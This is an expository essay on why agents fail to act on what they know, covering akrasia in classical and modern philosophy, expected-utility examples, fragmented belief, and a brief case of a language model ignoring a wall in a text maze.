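# Why agents fail to act on what they know: integration and values

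## What it means to know something and not act on it

A knowing-doing gap exists when an agent has information that favours one action, by its own standards or by those it professes, but takes another. An agent is anything that chooses what to do based on some picture of its situation, including people, organisations and some computer programs. Philosophers have argued about the human form of the gap since antiquity, and psychologists, management scholars and AI researchers have since studied it too. Their explanations fall into two broad families. Some hold that the knowledge played no part in the choice, or played a part but didn't control it, while others hold that the agent used the knowledge but wanted something else.

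In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel imagines a driver called Ben. Ben reads in an email that the bridge on his way to work will close for a month, and he realises at once that he needs another route. The next morning he drives towards the bridge and remembers the email only when he sees the bridge. He does the same the morning after that.

Organisations can fail in a similar way. Suppose the nurses at a hospital find that one model of infusion pump gives false alarms, and they log every false alarm. The purchasing office then orders forty more of that model, because it compares suppliers by price and nobody there opens the log.

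In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b, a language model from OpenAI, navigate a small text maze, where it had to fetch a key, pass a locked door and reach a goal. In three of the failures they examined, the model tried to walk into a wall. When the researchers asked it about the same position, it correctly answered each time that a wall blocked the direction it had chosen. They asked in separate runs, so the model may have worked out the answer when asked without having used it when it moved.

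### The parts of an agent and the rule for choosing

We can compare such different agents by dividing each into three parts. The world model is whatever in the agent represents how things are and what its actions would cause. The agent's values are what its choices actually steer towards, which may differ from what it professes. Action selection is the process that turns beliefs and values into one chosen action. Okcu and colleagues divide agents in nearly the same way, into belief, preference structure and decision mechanism. In the hospital, the parts belong to different people. The nurses hold the relevant piece of the world model, the board sets the values (or professes to), and the purchasing office selects the action. Whether real agents divide this neatly is open to dispute, but the division gives us a way to ask where a decision went wrong.

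Integration is the degree to which an agent retrieves, combines and uses what it represents when it selects an action. Ben fails to retrieve the email while he is driving. He also fails to combine what he knows when he persuades his spouse to fetch the cleaning, even though the new route would take him past the dry cleaner's. The model in the maze may have had the fact about the wall and not used it. In psychology, *Understanding Belief Behavior Correspondence Beliefs and Belief to Behavior Inferences* (2025) argues that earlier theories have not explained when a particular belief influences behaviour, and it treats the inference from belief to behaviour as a process in its own right. For example, believing that it will rain is not enough by itself to make someone take an umbrella.

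The standard account of how the parts should work together is expected utility theory, on which a rational agent chooses the act with the highest expected value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the rule in this form, with "EU" for what is here "EV":

EV(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o), summed over every outcome o in O

Here A is an act, O is the set of its possible outcomes, and o is any one of them. P_A(o) is the probability that o occurs if the agent does A. U(o) is the utility of o, a number for how much the agent prefers it, and Σ means "add up". The world model supplies the probabilities, values supply the utilities, and action selection is supposed to find the act with the largest total.

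The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), the companion entry on the rule's rivals, lists infinite value, goods that can't readily be compared, imprecise probabilities and risk aversion as the main problems for the rule. An agent that departs from the rule may therefore be following another defensible one. This matters less where one act is both safer and better on average, as in the example that follows.

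### One umbrella, four explanations

A person is about to leave home, and the forecast gives a 70% chance of rain. On a scale where higher numbers are worse, carrying an umbrella rates 1 whatever the weather, getting wet rates 10, and staying dry without an umbrella rates 0.

EV(leave it) = 0.7 × (−10) + 0.3 × 0 = −7

EV(take it) = −1

The person leaves it. Aversion to risk is no excuse, since taking the umbrella costs a certain 1 and leaving it is the gamble.

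The best choice depends on the proportions between these numbers as well as their order. The encyclopedia gives an umbrella example with a 60% chance of rain. If being dry with free hands is worth 10, being dry with an umbrella 5 and being wet 0, then taking the umbrella has the higher expected utility, 5 against 4. If the utilities are 8, 4 and 2 instead, the order of preference is the same, but leaving the umbrella is better, 4.4 against 4. So an observer who knows only that someone would rather be dry than wet cannot tell whether that person ought to carry an umbrella.

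Suppose the chance of rain is 70%, carrying an umbrella loses 1 point of value, and getting wet loses 10. Leaving the umbrella at home then loses 7 points on average, 6 more than taking it. Okcu and colleagues call this difference the belief-action gap: the expected value of the best action, given the agent's estimated beliefs and values, minus the expected value of the action it took. They distinguish this gap from the loss due to uncertainty. A person who could foresee the weather would take the umbrella only on wet days and lose 0.7 points on average, 0.3 less than someone who always takes it. A person who leaves the umbrella at home loses 6.3 points more on average than the person with perfect foresight. Of that difference, 0.3 comes from not knowing the weather and 6 from the choice to leave the umbrella.

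That calculation assumes that the person believes the forecast and minds the two nuisances as much as stated. Someone watching from across the street doesn't know whether either assumption is true, and at least four explanations fit what they see.

| Explanation | What would have to hold | Class |
|---|---|---|
| The person did not believe the forecast | Their own probability of rain was below 10% | No real knowledge |
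| The forecast did not come to mind at the door | They believed it and failed to retrieve it | Failed integration |
| It came to mind and habit prevailed | They retrieved it and it did not control the act | Failed integration |
| They dislike carrying an umbrella | Carrying one costs them more than 7 | Different values |

If getting wet is 10 times as bad as carrying an umbrella, leaving the umbrella at home is the better choice only when the probability of rain is below 10%. When the probability is 70%, leaving it is better only if carrying it is more than 70% as bad as getting wet. That could be true of someone who strongly dislikes carrying it or hardly minds getting wet. If a person judges that it would be best to take the umbrella but intentionally leaves it, philosophers call this akrasia, or weakness of will, and they disagree about whether it is possible.

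The explanations can also combine. Suppose someone puts the chance of rain at 30% and the inconvenience of carrying an umbrella at 4. The low estimate of rain wouldn't be enough on its own to make leaving the umbrella the better choice, because the expected inconvenience would be 3 for leaving it and 1 for carrying it. The high inconvenience of carrying wouldn't be enough on its own either, because the figures would be 7 and 4. With both, the figures are 3 and 4, so leaving it is better. Looking for a single cause of an omission like this can therefore be a mistake.

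### Professed and held belief

A person who sincerely says at breakfast that it will probably rain has expressed a professed belief. Whether it is also a held belief, one that shapes what else they expect and do, depends partly on what belief is.

Many accounts tie belief to action. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, people commonly take beliefs to be unified by their role in producing intentional action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) sets out philosophical definitions based on this role. For a dispositionalist, to believe something is to be disposed to act, and on broader versions also to think and feel, as though it were true. For a functionalist, a belief is a state with a certain causal role, which includes combining with a desire to produce an intention. Suppose a person claims to believe weather forecasts but never takes an umbrella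 after a bad one, hangs out washing under black clouds, and is astonished by every shower. On these views, it is hard to say that they believe the forecasts. Without that belief, they have no knowledge to act on, and so no gap between what they know and what they do.

Failing to take an umbrella once shows much less about what a person believes. Philosophers since at least Roderick Chisholm in 1957 have objected to the older dispositional theories because the same belief leads to different behaviour depending on a person's other beliefs and desires. Someone who expects rain takes an umbrella only if they also believe that it keeps water off and do not want to get wet. Philosophers also distinguish occurrent belief, which a person is thinking about now, from dispositional belief, which they keep even while asleep or thinking of lunch. Someone who forgets the forecast at the door can still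 believe it in the dispositional sense.

Philosophers disagree about what people believe when their words and actions persistently conflict. One view, which Marley-Payne calls intellectualism in *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, is that they believe what they say. In *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, Schwitzgebel defends the opposing view, which he calls pragmatist, that people fully believe something only if they also live by it.

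Philosophers disagree about what someone like Ben believes when he absent-mindedly acts as if a bridge is open, despite having evidence that it is closed. Aaron Zimmerman, discussing a similar case, argues that the person believes what he would say on reflection, because it would be out of place to call him ignorant or try to persuade him with arguments. Schwitzgebel replies that we can still remind Ben of the evidence he is neglecting, and that Ben himself may feel stupid for having thought the bridge was open. David Hunter holds that in some cases of this kind a person's conduct determines what he believes, but Schwitzgebel objects that this ignores which side the person would take in an argument. On another view, confidence changes with the situation, so a person could be 70% confident of rain at breakfast and 5% confident at the door. Schwitzgebel objects that this view gives no account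 of what the person believes in between. Rowbottom's *How Might Degrees of Belief Shift?* defends the view against its critics and describes two mechanisms that could produce the shift.

Schwitzgebel himself holds that Ben neither quite believes nor quite fails to believe that the bridge is closed. He compares such cases to a computer that runs well except after a print job. A careful owner would describe when it crashes rather than insist on calling it stable or unstable. This seems the most useful of the answers, but it makes the first two classes in the table harder to separate. If full belief requires that information guide conduct broadly, then every serious failure of integration is also a partial failure of belief.

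A more modest notion of knowledge keeps them apart. An agent knows something, for the purpose of explaining its decisions, if it has the information, finds it credible, and can use it in at least some circumstances, such as answering a question. Ben knows the forecast in this sense, but someone who can recite it and thinks forecasters are always wrong does not. Philosophers usually require more of knowledge, including truth, but a well-founded forecast counts here even if the day turns out dry, because the person has to decide before seeing whether it rains.

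### Reasonable distrust of an argument

It can also be sensible to follow an argument, find no fault in it, and still not act on it. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, first published in 2013, Alexander (2019) recalls reading the pseudohistorian Immanuel Velikovsky. The book seemed obviously correct to him, but so did the rebuttals, and then the rebuttals of the rebuttals. He stopped going back and forth after he read other unorthodox authors, several of them almost as persuasive, whose theories could not all be true. He concluded that his feeling of conviction was worthless as evidence about ancient history, and that he should accept what professional archaeologists believe.

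Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows why this is reasonable. In terms of odds, and taking as the evidence that an argument convinces the listener:

odds afterwards = odds before × P(convinced if the claim is true) ÷ P(convinced if it is false)

Suppose a listener gives a startling theory a 2% chance of being true, then hears a convincing argument for it. If this listener finds arguments for false theories convincing as often as arguments for true ones, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the estimate stays at 2%. A better judge, who finds arguments for false theories convincing only a third as often as arguments for true ones, should raise the estimate to just under 6%. If the theory were a forecast of rain, that would still be below the 10% chance at which an umbrella is worth carrying. Either listener can consistently admit to having no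 answer to the argument and still not act on it.

Alexander goes further and suggests that for nearly everyone, nearly all the time, it is a mistake to take ideas seriously, meaning to act on whatever one cannot refute. His evidence is anecdotal, and it is hard to see how one would quantify the claim. He reserves his own distrust for fields that he knows little about and that are notorious for deceptive arguments. He also concedes that although people who never learn such distrust fall for more nonsense, they are the only ones likely to notice when something everybody accepts is wrong. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* adds another reason to hold on to one's beliefs, since anyone who gave up every conclusion they could not prove to a determined sceptic would have almost none left.

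People can more easily claim to distrust an argument than act as if they do. Someone who really gives a theory a 2% chance of being true will bet against it, and will be just as wary of an equally clever argument for a conclusion they like. If someone distrusts arguments only when acting on them would be inconvenient, their inaction more likely comes from their values than from doubt.

### What counts as a gap

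An agent has a knowing-doing gap when it has information, gives it enough weight that its own values or the values it professes favor a particular action, and does something else. In the umbrella example, enough weight means believing that the probability of rain is above 10%. Leaving the umbrella at home because you never saw the forecast is ignorance, not a gap. But a person who saw the forecast, believed it and forgot the umbrella has a gap, even if they come home dry.

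The phrase "or by those it professes" covers cases where the agent's values explain its behavior. If carrying an umbrella is worth −8 to this person, then leaving it at home, at −7, is the right choice by their own values. A gap remains only if they have been telling their friends that an umbrella is no trouble, and that gap is between what they say and what they want. If carrying it is really worth −1, leaving it makes them 6 worse off by their own values, and something went wrong between learning the forecast and leaving the house.

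## Whether anyone can act against their own better judgement

Socrates would have denied that anyone could leave the umbrella at home while really knowing that it was better to take it. In Plato's *Protagoras*, a dialogue from the fourth century BC, he argues against what he takes to be the common opinion that people often know what is best and are able to do it, but do something else because pleasure, pain, love, fear or some other passion overcomes them. He complains that people who think this treat knowledge as a slave that any other force can drag about.

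### Socrates' argument

Socrates has in mind people who give in to food, drink or sex. An example is a man who has one more glass of wine late in the evening, although he has to get up early. Socrates argues that this man cannot have known better.

1. Most people call such a pleasure bad only because of what comes later, such as illness or poverty, which bring pain or prevent other pleasures. They call surgery and military service good, though painful, because of the health or safety that follows. So pleasure and pain are their only standard of good and bad.
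2. "Pleasant" and "good" are therefore two names for one thing, and so are "painful" and "bad".
3. Most people explain the man's conduct by saying that he knew the wine was bad for him and that pleasure overcame him.
4. If we swap the names, they are saying that he did something bad, knowing it was bad, because good overcame him. Since they blame him, the good must have been too small to justify the bad. To be "overcome" is just to accept a larger bad for the sake of a smaller good.
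5. Pleasures and pains differ only in amount. Their distance in time does not change the amount, but near ones look larger, as near objects do to the eye.
6. Nobody willingly chooses what he thinks is the worse of two things he could do.
7. So the man misjudged the amounts. He lacked the art of measuring pleasures and pains, and that lack is a kind of ignorance.

Suppose a man cares only about his total pleasure minus pain, and drinking a glass of wine would give him 3 units of pleasure tonight and a headache that takes away 5 tomorrow. If he gets both figures right, he has no motive to drink. If he drinks anyway, he must have got one of them wrong, perhaps taking the 3 for a 6 because the glass was in front of him.

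Protagoras hesitates at first, with reason, over whether everything pleasant is good. If honour is good for some reason other than the pleasure it brings, it is not absurd to say that pleasure overcame a man's knowledge of what was honourable. A nearby pleasure might also attract him more strongly without looking bigger than it is, and Socrates does not show otherwise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008), the philosopher Alfred Mele holds that rewards that seem close can move people out of proportion to the value they place on them, an effect related to what economists call present bias. The man would then know that 3 is less than 5 and drink anyway. Socrates rules this out only by claiming that it is not in human nature to pursue what one thinks is bad, which is close to what he set out to prove.

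### Having knowledge and using it

Aristotle, in Book VII of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, objects that Socrates' view plainly contradicts what we observe. He also rejects the easy compromise that people act against their opinions but never against their knowledge, because some people are as sure of their opinions as others are of what they know. But he takes Socrates' puzzle seriously and asks in what sense the man with the wine knows better. We say that people know something both when they are using the knowledge and when they have it but are not using it. Aristotle finds it strange for anyone to act against knowledge they are using, but not against knowledge they merely have.

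Aristotle explains the difference with what philosophers call a practical syllogism, which is reasoning from a general rule and a particular fact to an action. If someone thinks that everything sweet ought to be tasted, and that this is sweet, they taste it at once unless something prevents them. The action takes the place of a conclusion, and it doesn't follow from the rule alone. A person may know that dry food is good for human beings, that he is a human being, and that food of a certain kind is dry, and still not eat what is on his plate because he doesn't know, or isn't considering, that it is food of that kind.

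In a case of temptation there are two rules and only one of them connects with the facts. Applied to the wine, the reasoning would look like this:

| | Reasoning against drinking | Reasoning for drinking |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | I shouldn't drink late before an early start | Wine is pleasant |
| Particular fact | This would be drinking late before an early start | This is wine |
| State of the particular fact | Missing, or present but unused | In use, with appetite behind it |
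| Result | None | He drinks |

Aristotle compares people in the grip of anger or sexual desire to people who are asleep, mad or drunk. Saying "I really shouldn't" while pouring a drink does little to prove that the speaker knows it, since drunk people can recite the verses of Empedocles, and beginners in a science can string its phrases together before they understand it. Aristotle concedes to Socrates that passion never overcomes knowledge of the general rule, but he thinks it can overcome the perception that a particular case falls under that rule.

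This view is an ancestor of the modern view that gaps between knowledge and action are failures of integration, and of the idea that a mind can be fragmented, with information available for talking but not for acting. It fits the driver who heads for the closed bridge, but it fits other cases badly. In the 1950s the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin described taking two portions of an ice-cream dessert that the kitchen had divided into one portion per diner. He didn't snatch or gobble, and he remarked that we often give in to temptation calmly, "and even with finesse". Someone who does this seems to be well aware that the second portion is somebody else's.

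### A soul with parts

Plato later gave an explanation that handles Austin's dessert better. Richard Holton's lecture notes *Akrasia* (2009) contrast Socrates' position in the *Protagoras* with Plato's later picture of a divided psyche, which the *Phaedrus* compares to a chariot. Plato argues for this division in Book 4 of the *Republic*. One thing cannot do opposite things at the same time, in the same respect and towards the same object, yet a thirsty person sometimes wants to drink and refuses to. So the part of him that pulls him towards the drink, which Plato calls appetite, must be different from the part that holds him back, which Plato calls reason.

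Plato adds a third part of the soul, spirit, the seat of anger and pride, and illustrates it with a man called Leontius. Leontius walks past some corpses near the executioner, wants to look at them, and is disgusted with himself for wanting to. He covers his eyes for a while, then runs up to the bodies and stares, cursing his own eyes. He knows what he is doing, but the part of him that wants to look overcomes the parts that oppose it.

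This account is an ancestor of the explanation from values, but it assigns the values to parts of a person. Appetite gets what it wants and makes no mistake. Only the whole person has acted against his judgement, and only if we identify him with his reason. Otherwise, each part may be pursuing what looks good to it, which is how Socrates said people always behave.

Aristotle and Plato would also expect different things to help. A reminder at the right moment should rescue someone who has failed to notice that his rule applies. Neither a reminder nor more argument would help Leontius, who needs a weaker appetite or a stronger resistance to it. Aristotle reports a similar puzzle, illustrated with the proverb "when water chokes, what is one to wash it down with?" Someone who pursues pleasure out of conviction might change his mind, but it is unclear what anyone could say to a person who already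 agrees that he should stop.

### Davidson's three principles

Modern discussion of the problem starts largely from Donald Davidson's "How is Weakness of the Will Possible?" (1970). Davidson defined an akratic, or "incontinent", action as one that a person does intentionally while believing that an alternative is open to them and judging that, all things considered, the alternative would be better. The definition makes no reference to pleasure or morality. Berkich (2006), in *On Two Solutions to Akrasia*, repeats an example of Davidson's in which a man throws a fallen branch off a park path and into a hedge, then worries on the tram home that it may stick out and hurt someone. After considering the matter, he decides that it would be better to stay on the tram, but he gets off and goes back to return the branch to the path. He acts on a scruple that he had already judged not worth acting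 on, rather than on a bodily appetite.

Davidson found three claims plausible that seem unable to be true together:

- P1. If people want to do x more than y, and think they are free to do either, then they do x if they intentionally do one of the two.
- P2. If people judge that x would be better than y, they want to do x more than y.
- P3. Some people act akratically.

Suppose the man with the wine judges that it would be better to stop. By P2, he wants to stop more than he wants to drink. By P1, if he intentionally does one or the other, he stops. So he can't intentionally drink. The same reasoning applies to everyone, which contradicts P3.

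Davidson's solution was to distinguish the unconditional judgement that stopping is better than drinking from the conditional judgement that stopping is better in the light of everything I have considered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with Hercule Poirot, who may think that all the evidence he has seen points to Colonel Mustard and still not conclude that Mustard did it, perhaps because he wants more evidence. P2 concerns unconditional judgements, but the akratic person has judged only conditionally that stopping is better. In Holton's version, a person who eats cake against her better judgement holds that not eating it is best given all the considerations, and that eating it is best given how delicious it is. She bases her unconditional judgement on the deliciousness alone and acts on that judgement.

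She hasn't contradicted herself, since a judgement about what some set of considerations supports is consistent with an unconditional judgement the other way. Davidson still thought she was irrational, because she violates what he called the principle of continence, that we should do whatever we judge best given all the available relevant reasons. She has a reason to eat the cake but, given what she thinks counts against it, no reason to eat it rather than leave it, so she can't make full sense of her own action.

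Most later philosophers think that Davidson's account leaves out the hardest cases. Michael Bratman described a man called Sam, who is depressed and well into a bottle of wine although he needs a clear head early the next day. A friend asks how he can think it best to drink. Sam replies that he thinks it would be best to abstain, but he is drinking anyway. Nothing suggests that Sam has stopped at a conditional judgement and is waiting for further evidence. Davidson has to say either that Sam has done this or that Sam is wrong about what he thinks. Berkich calls what Sam appears to do "last-ditch akrasia", a term from David Pears, and notes that Davidson can deal with it only by denying that it is possible.

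Berkich also argues that Davidson's solution is at root Aristotle's, although Davidson rejected Aristotle for depicting a battle between reason and passion. In both accounts, the person reasons most of the way to the right action but doesn't take the last step, which would connect the reasoning to the action. Davidson therefore also sees a failure of integration, and Sam's case is a problem for him for the same reason that Austin's dessert is a problem for Aristotle.

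Others doubt that such actions are always irrational. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn thinks he ought to turn in his friend Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but can't bring himself to do it. Nomy Arpaly gives the example of Emily, a student who believes she should finish her doctorate in chemistry, discounts her growing misery each time she reconsiders, and one day quits on impulse. Emily is badly suited to chemistry, so her impulse reflects more of what she has reason to care about than her judgement does. Arpaly concludes that a person's best judgement has no more authority than their other beliefs. Defenders of Davidson's view answer that Emily still reasoned badly, because she ignored her own conclusion. Both points can be right, since Emily did the sensible thing but had no way of seeing that at the time.

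### Whether a judgement can move anyone by itself

Sam's case would not be a puzzle if P2 were false, and David Hume gave a general reason to doubt P2. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature*, he argues that reason alone never moves anyone to act. Reasoning either compares abstract ideas, as in arithmetic, or discovers causes and effects. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to know what will pay his debts, and without that want the sum would not affect what he does. Learning that one thing causes another doesn't move us either if we are indifferent to both. Hume holds that reason can direct an impulse but can't produce one, and he infers that it can't resist one either, because only a contrary impulse could do that.

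The same point follows from the formula for expected value. If an agent assigns the same utility to every outcome, every act has the same expected value, whatever the probabilities, because they add up to 1. Learning more about the world would never give such an agent a reason to choose one act over another.

Hume allows that a passion can be unreasonable in a loose sense, when it rests on a false belief or when a person picks means that won't work. Someone who wants a fruit because he thinks it is delicious will stop wanting it when he learns that it isn't. But Hume says that a preference involving no such mistake is not contrary to reason, even when the person prefers what he admits is his own lesser good. A trivial good can produce the stronger desire, just as a one-pound weight can lift a hundred pounds if it has the better position. Hume thinks that when people describe reason as defeating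 passion, a calm passion has defeated a violent one. Calm passions, such as kindness to children or a general desire for what is good, cause so little disturbance that people mistake them for reasoning. On this account, the man with the wine knows the facts, but tonight his desire for wine is stronger than his steady wish to be fit in the morning.

The main opposition comes from internalists, who hold that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is thereby moved, at least to some degree, to do it. R. M. Hare defended an extreme form of this view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out in steps. The function of a judgement such as "I ought to stop drinking" is to guide conduct, so it must entail an answer to the question "What shall I do?" Only a command to oneself, "Let me stop", can answer that question, and anyone who sincerely accepts a command carries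 it out if they can. So a man who could stop drinking but carries on does not really think he ought to stop. Hare could therefore describe an apparent case of akrasia in only two ways. Either the person was psychologically unable to do otherwise, as Hare thought Medea was, or they were using "ought" in inverted commas, to mean what most people would say they ought to do.

Hare could agree with Hume that beliefs alone don't move us, since he did not think that "I ought to stop" expresses an ordinary belief. Anyone who thinks that moral judgements are beliefs must give up either Hume's claim or the internalist claim that moral judgements motivate. Externalists give up the internalist claim and say that a moral judgement moves only those who also want to be moral. Hare thought that this made nonsense of practical thinking. If it were right, he said, choosing the option one thinks is worse would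 be no odder than noticing the roundest stone on the ground and picking up another.

Externalists rely heavily on the amoralist, an imagined person who makes moral judgements sincerely, understands them, and doesn't care. If there could be such a person, internalism would be false. Hare would reply that she is using moral words in inverted commas, to report what other people think is wrong. That explains a cynic who repeats what respectable people say, but it works less well for a woman who reasons her way to the conclusion that eating meat is wrong, in a town where everybody else thinks it is fine, and then eats it without a qualm. She can't be reporting her neighbours' opinion. Michael Smith, an internalist, instead compares the amoralist to a person blind from birth who learns to apply colour words correctly. We may doubt that this person has fully mastered the concept of red, and we may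 have the same doubt about the amoralist and "wrong". But the two sides can agree about everything the amoralist says and does, so it is hard to see what observation would settle the dispute. If the externalists are right, she is the purest case of a difference in values, because her knowledge is complete and her reasoning works.

The depressed person is a more troubling example because such people exist. Tenenbaum's *Akrasia and Irrationality* describes a man who knows that he could go to work and help support his family, but stays in bed. The traditional name for his condition is accidie. Unlike the man with the wine, he isn't attracted to anything else, including staying in bed. He also differs from the amoralist, because he may have cared a great deal about his family's welfare last month and may be ashamed now. Michael Stocker used such cases to show that whether people are moved by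 what they judge good depends on their mood, energy and interest.

Hare could say that the man is unable to get up, and in severe depression that may be true. In milder cases, a visitor or a ringing telephone can get him out of bed, so he seems able to get up. Many internalists have therefore adopted the weaker claim that moral judgements motivate people in so far as those people are practically rational, and they count depression among the things that interfere. This is more believable, but it means they can no longer infer judgement from conduct as Hare does, since the man may stay in bed because he is depressed and still think he ought to get up.

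It is also unclear which family of explanations fits him, because the same facts can be described in two ways, depending on what counts as his values. If his values are whatever he pursues through his choices, the illness has changed or suspended them, and a follower of Hume would say that his calm passions have faded. If his values include what he sincerely judges to be good, they are intact but no longer guide what he does.

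### Changes of mind and broken resolutions

Tenenbaum points out that people like Sam could change their minds as the temptation comes near, act on the new judgement, and change back in time to regret it. They would then not be acting against a judgement they held at the time. This possibility challenges the assumption, shared by everyone in this debate except Socrates and Hare, that such people still hold the better judgement when they act.

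Tenenbaum answers with the case of a divorce lawyer. She has excellent reasons to keep a famous client's secrets, she understands them, and she has often resisted the urge to gossip. One evening, at a party, she tells a scandalous story and regrets it immediately. If she changed her mind, she must have dropped a stable, well-founded judgement for reasons she could see were bad, then readopted it a moment later, both times without new information. That would be at least as irrational as akrasia, and a more complicated explanation. Tenenbaum concludes that we should attribute akrasia to her. The argument works well for cases like hers, where the judgement is firm and would be lost only briefly. It is weaker if temptation regularly shifts people's judgements by some mechanism unrelated to reasons, because a brief change of mind would then need no special explanation.

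Holton argued in 1999 that weakness of will, as people ordinarily use the phrase, means giving up a resolution too easily. He reserves the word akrasia for acting against one's better judgement. On his account, weakness of will doesn't depend on what the person thinks at the moment of acting. A resolution is an intention formed to withstand desires one expects to have later. Suppose I know I'll feel lazy on Tuesday, so I decide on Monday to run five miles the next day. My will is weak if I then stay at home because I feel lazy, but not if I stay at home because I broke my leg that morning. Holton accepts that telling such cases apart requires a view about when it is reasonable to reconsider a resolution.

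The two failures can occur separately. A runner who persuades himself that rest would do him more good has abandoned his resolution, but he isn't akratic, because he is doing what he now thinks best. Yao argues in *Strong-willed Akrasia* that people can also show strength of will in acting against their best judgement. Holton mentions someone who resolves to go without water for two days to see what it feels like. If he comes to think that he ought to drink but carries on anyway, he is akratic even though he has kept his resolution.

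In *What in the world is weakness of will?*, Holton and May ran experiments on how people use the phrase "weakness of will" and concluded that neither Holton's original account of that usage nor Mele's rival one was quite right. They suggest that people apply the phrase based on several factors rather than a single definition. Tenenbaum adds that revising a resolution need not be a fault. For example, someone with anorexic tendencies who has resolved not to eat dessert, and who decides at the table that he should enjoy himself more, has reconsidered for the better.

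The distinction is still useful, because broken resolutions are much easier to establish than akrasia. A friend who heard the runner's plan on Monday and finds him on the sofa on Tuesday knows that he hasn't kept to it. To know whether he is akratic, the friend would have to find out whether he still thinks he should run, and the runner has a motive to distort his answer. If he says that rest is better for him after all, he can deny that he acted against his own judgement. Alison McIntyre thinks that this usually makes things worse, because a person who fails to run but admits that he ought to have gone has at least kept a clear view of his reasons.

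## Knowledge that does not reach the decision

Sam has the better judgement in mind while he drinks his wine. In many other cases, the knowledge that would have changed the decision doesn't come to mind at all. In *Fragmented Models of Belief*, Andy Egan (2021) describes a friend who was watching a film during a thunderstorm when the house lost power. The friend went upstairs to check email instead and tried to turn on the computer.

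The friend was embarrassed, as people are when they have overlooked something they already knew. If asked whether a computer works in a power cut, the friend would have answered correctly. But the friend went upstairs deliberately, and we would normally explain that by saying that the friend expected the computer to work. So we need one belief to explain the trip upstairs and the opposite belief to explain the embarrassment.

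Standard theories of belief can't supply both. They describe everything a person believes with a single object, such as one assignment of probabilities, and use it to explain everything the person does. Frank Ramsey called belief a map by which we steer, and on these theories each of us has only one map at a time.

### Beliefs in fragments

In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), David Lewis gave an example from his life in Princeton. He once believed that Nassau Street ran roughly east-west, that the nearby railroad ran roughly north-south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs can't all be true. Lewis explained that his beliefs were divided into overlapping fragments, each consistent, which "came into action in different situations". One fragment contained the belief about the street's direction, another contained the belief about the railroad's, and both contained the belief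 that the two were parallel. No fragment contained all three, so he never believed the impossible combination. Once he put the fragments together, he concluded that the street and the railroad both ran roughly northeast-southwest.

Egan prefers the philosopher Seth Yalcin's image of belief as an atlas, in which we steer by different pages at different times, to the idea that Lewis has one map with a contradiction on it. Egan argues that someone with a single contradictory map of Princeton should be baffled everywhere, or choose directions at random. But in Egan's version of the story, Lewis confidently points one way for north when he is on the street and another way when he is on the train.

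Some survey evidence suggests that ordinary people hold inconsistent beliefs in this way. *Fragmented and conflicted* reports a survey in which laypeople rated their agreement with verbal and pictorial descriptions of seeing. Many accepted both direct realism, roughly the view that we see objects themselves, and indirect realism, roughly the view that we see them by way of something in the mind. That fits fragmentation, but agreeing with two descriptions on a questionnaire doesn't show that each guides a different part of someone's conduct.

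### Access tables

To predict what someone with fragmented beliefs will do, we need to know which information they can use and when. *Fragmentation and information access* (Elga and Rayo, 2019) compares two phone books with the same listings, one sorted by name and the other by number. Computer hackers in the early 1980s prized the second kind because it let them look up the name for a number. Memory can also make information easier to retrieve in one direction than the other. Elga and Rayo's character Jack can say at once that Beatrice Ogden is the person in apartment 23-H, but if someone asks him who lives in 23-H, he can't produce the name.

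Elga and Rayo represent such a person with an access table, which lists the information immediately available in each kind of situation. Here is one for Egan's friend, with an added column for what the friend does.

| Situation | Information available | What the friend does |
|---|---|---|
| Someone asks whether computers work in a power cut | Computers need mains power | Says no |
| The television goes dark | The power is out, and the television needs it | Gives up on the film |
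| Choosing something else to do | The computer upstairs is good for email | Goes upstairs and flips the switch |
| The computer stays dark | The power is out, and the computer needs it | Feels foolish |

The first and third rows show how one person can answer a question correctly and then act as if ignorant of the answer. In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (2021), Elga and Rayo put probabilities in each row and adapt the rule of expected utility to them:

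EV_c(A) = Σ P_c,A(o) × U(o)

Here c is the situation in which the agent is choosing, and the probabilities come from the row for c. Suppose reading email has a value of 5 to the friend and climbing the stairs has a value of −1. If the third row gives a 95% chance that the computer will work, going upstairs has an expected value of 0.95 × 5 − 1 = 3.75, which is better than the 0 for staying put. When the information in the first two rows is combined, the chance is 0 and the expected value of going upstairs is −1.

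So the size of the belief-action gap depends on how an observer estimates the friend's beliefs. An observer who asks the friend questions will find that the friend lost 1 point by going upstairs, while one who infers the friend's beliefs from the trip itself will find no loss.

Access tables can also describe people who do things they can't put into words. Competent cyclists typically begin a right turn by steering left, yet most of them say the opposite when they explain how to turn. Elga and Rayo also discuss a patient with visual agnosia, an impairment of visual recognition, who could neither report the angle of a slot nor hold a card at the same angle, but who turned the card correctly as she reached out to put it through the slot. An interviewer would have underestimated what she knew and overestimated what Egan's friend would use.

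The main danger with these tables is that if we may add a new row for every occasion, we can match any behaviour by choosing the right beliefs for each row, and the table explains nothing. Norby makes a related complaint in *Against fragmentation*, that talk of fragments, as philosophers commonly use it, doesn't refer to anything psychological. Elga and Rayo accept that their tables leave open what mechanism links information to situations. They ask only that the rows be fine enough to capture most of what a person is disposed to do and coarse enough to describe it systematically. That is a reasonable standard for a description, but "the friend's beliefs are fragmented" is a weak explanation of the trip upstairs unless we can also say in advance when the friend will forget about the power.

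### Consequences that nobody has worked out

A person can also remember every relevant fact and not see what follows from them. Standard decision theory cannot represent this failure because it assumes that agents are logically omniscient, meaning certain of every logical truth, however hard it is to prove. Elga and Rayo illustrate the problem with an example in which Watson has seconds to solve a logic problem that takes experts hours, or Moriarty will set off a bomb. Moriarty has carelessly left the answer on a note within reach. According to the standard theory, Watson is already certain of the answer, so looking at the note would be a waste of effort.

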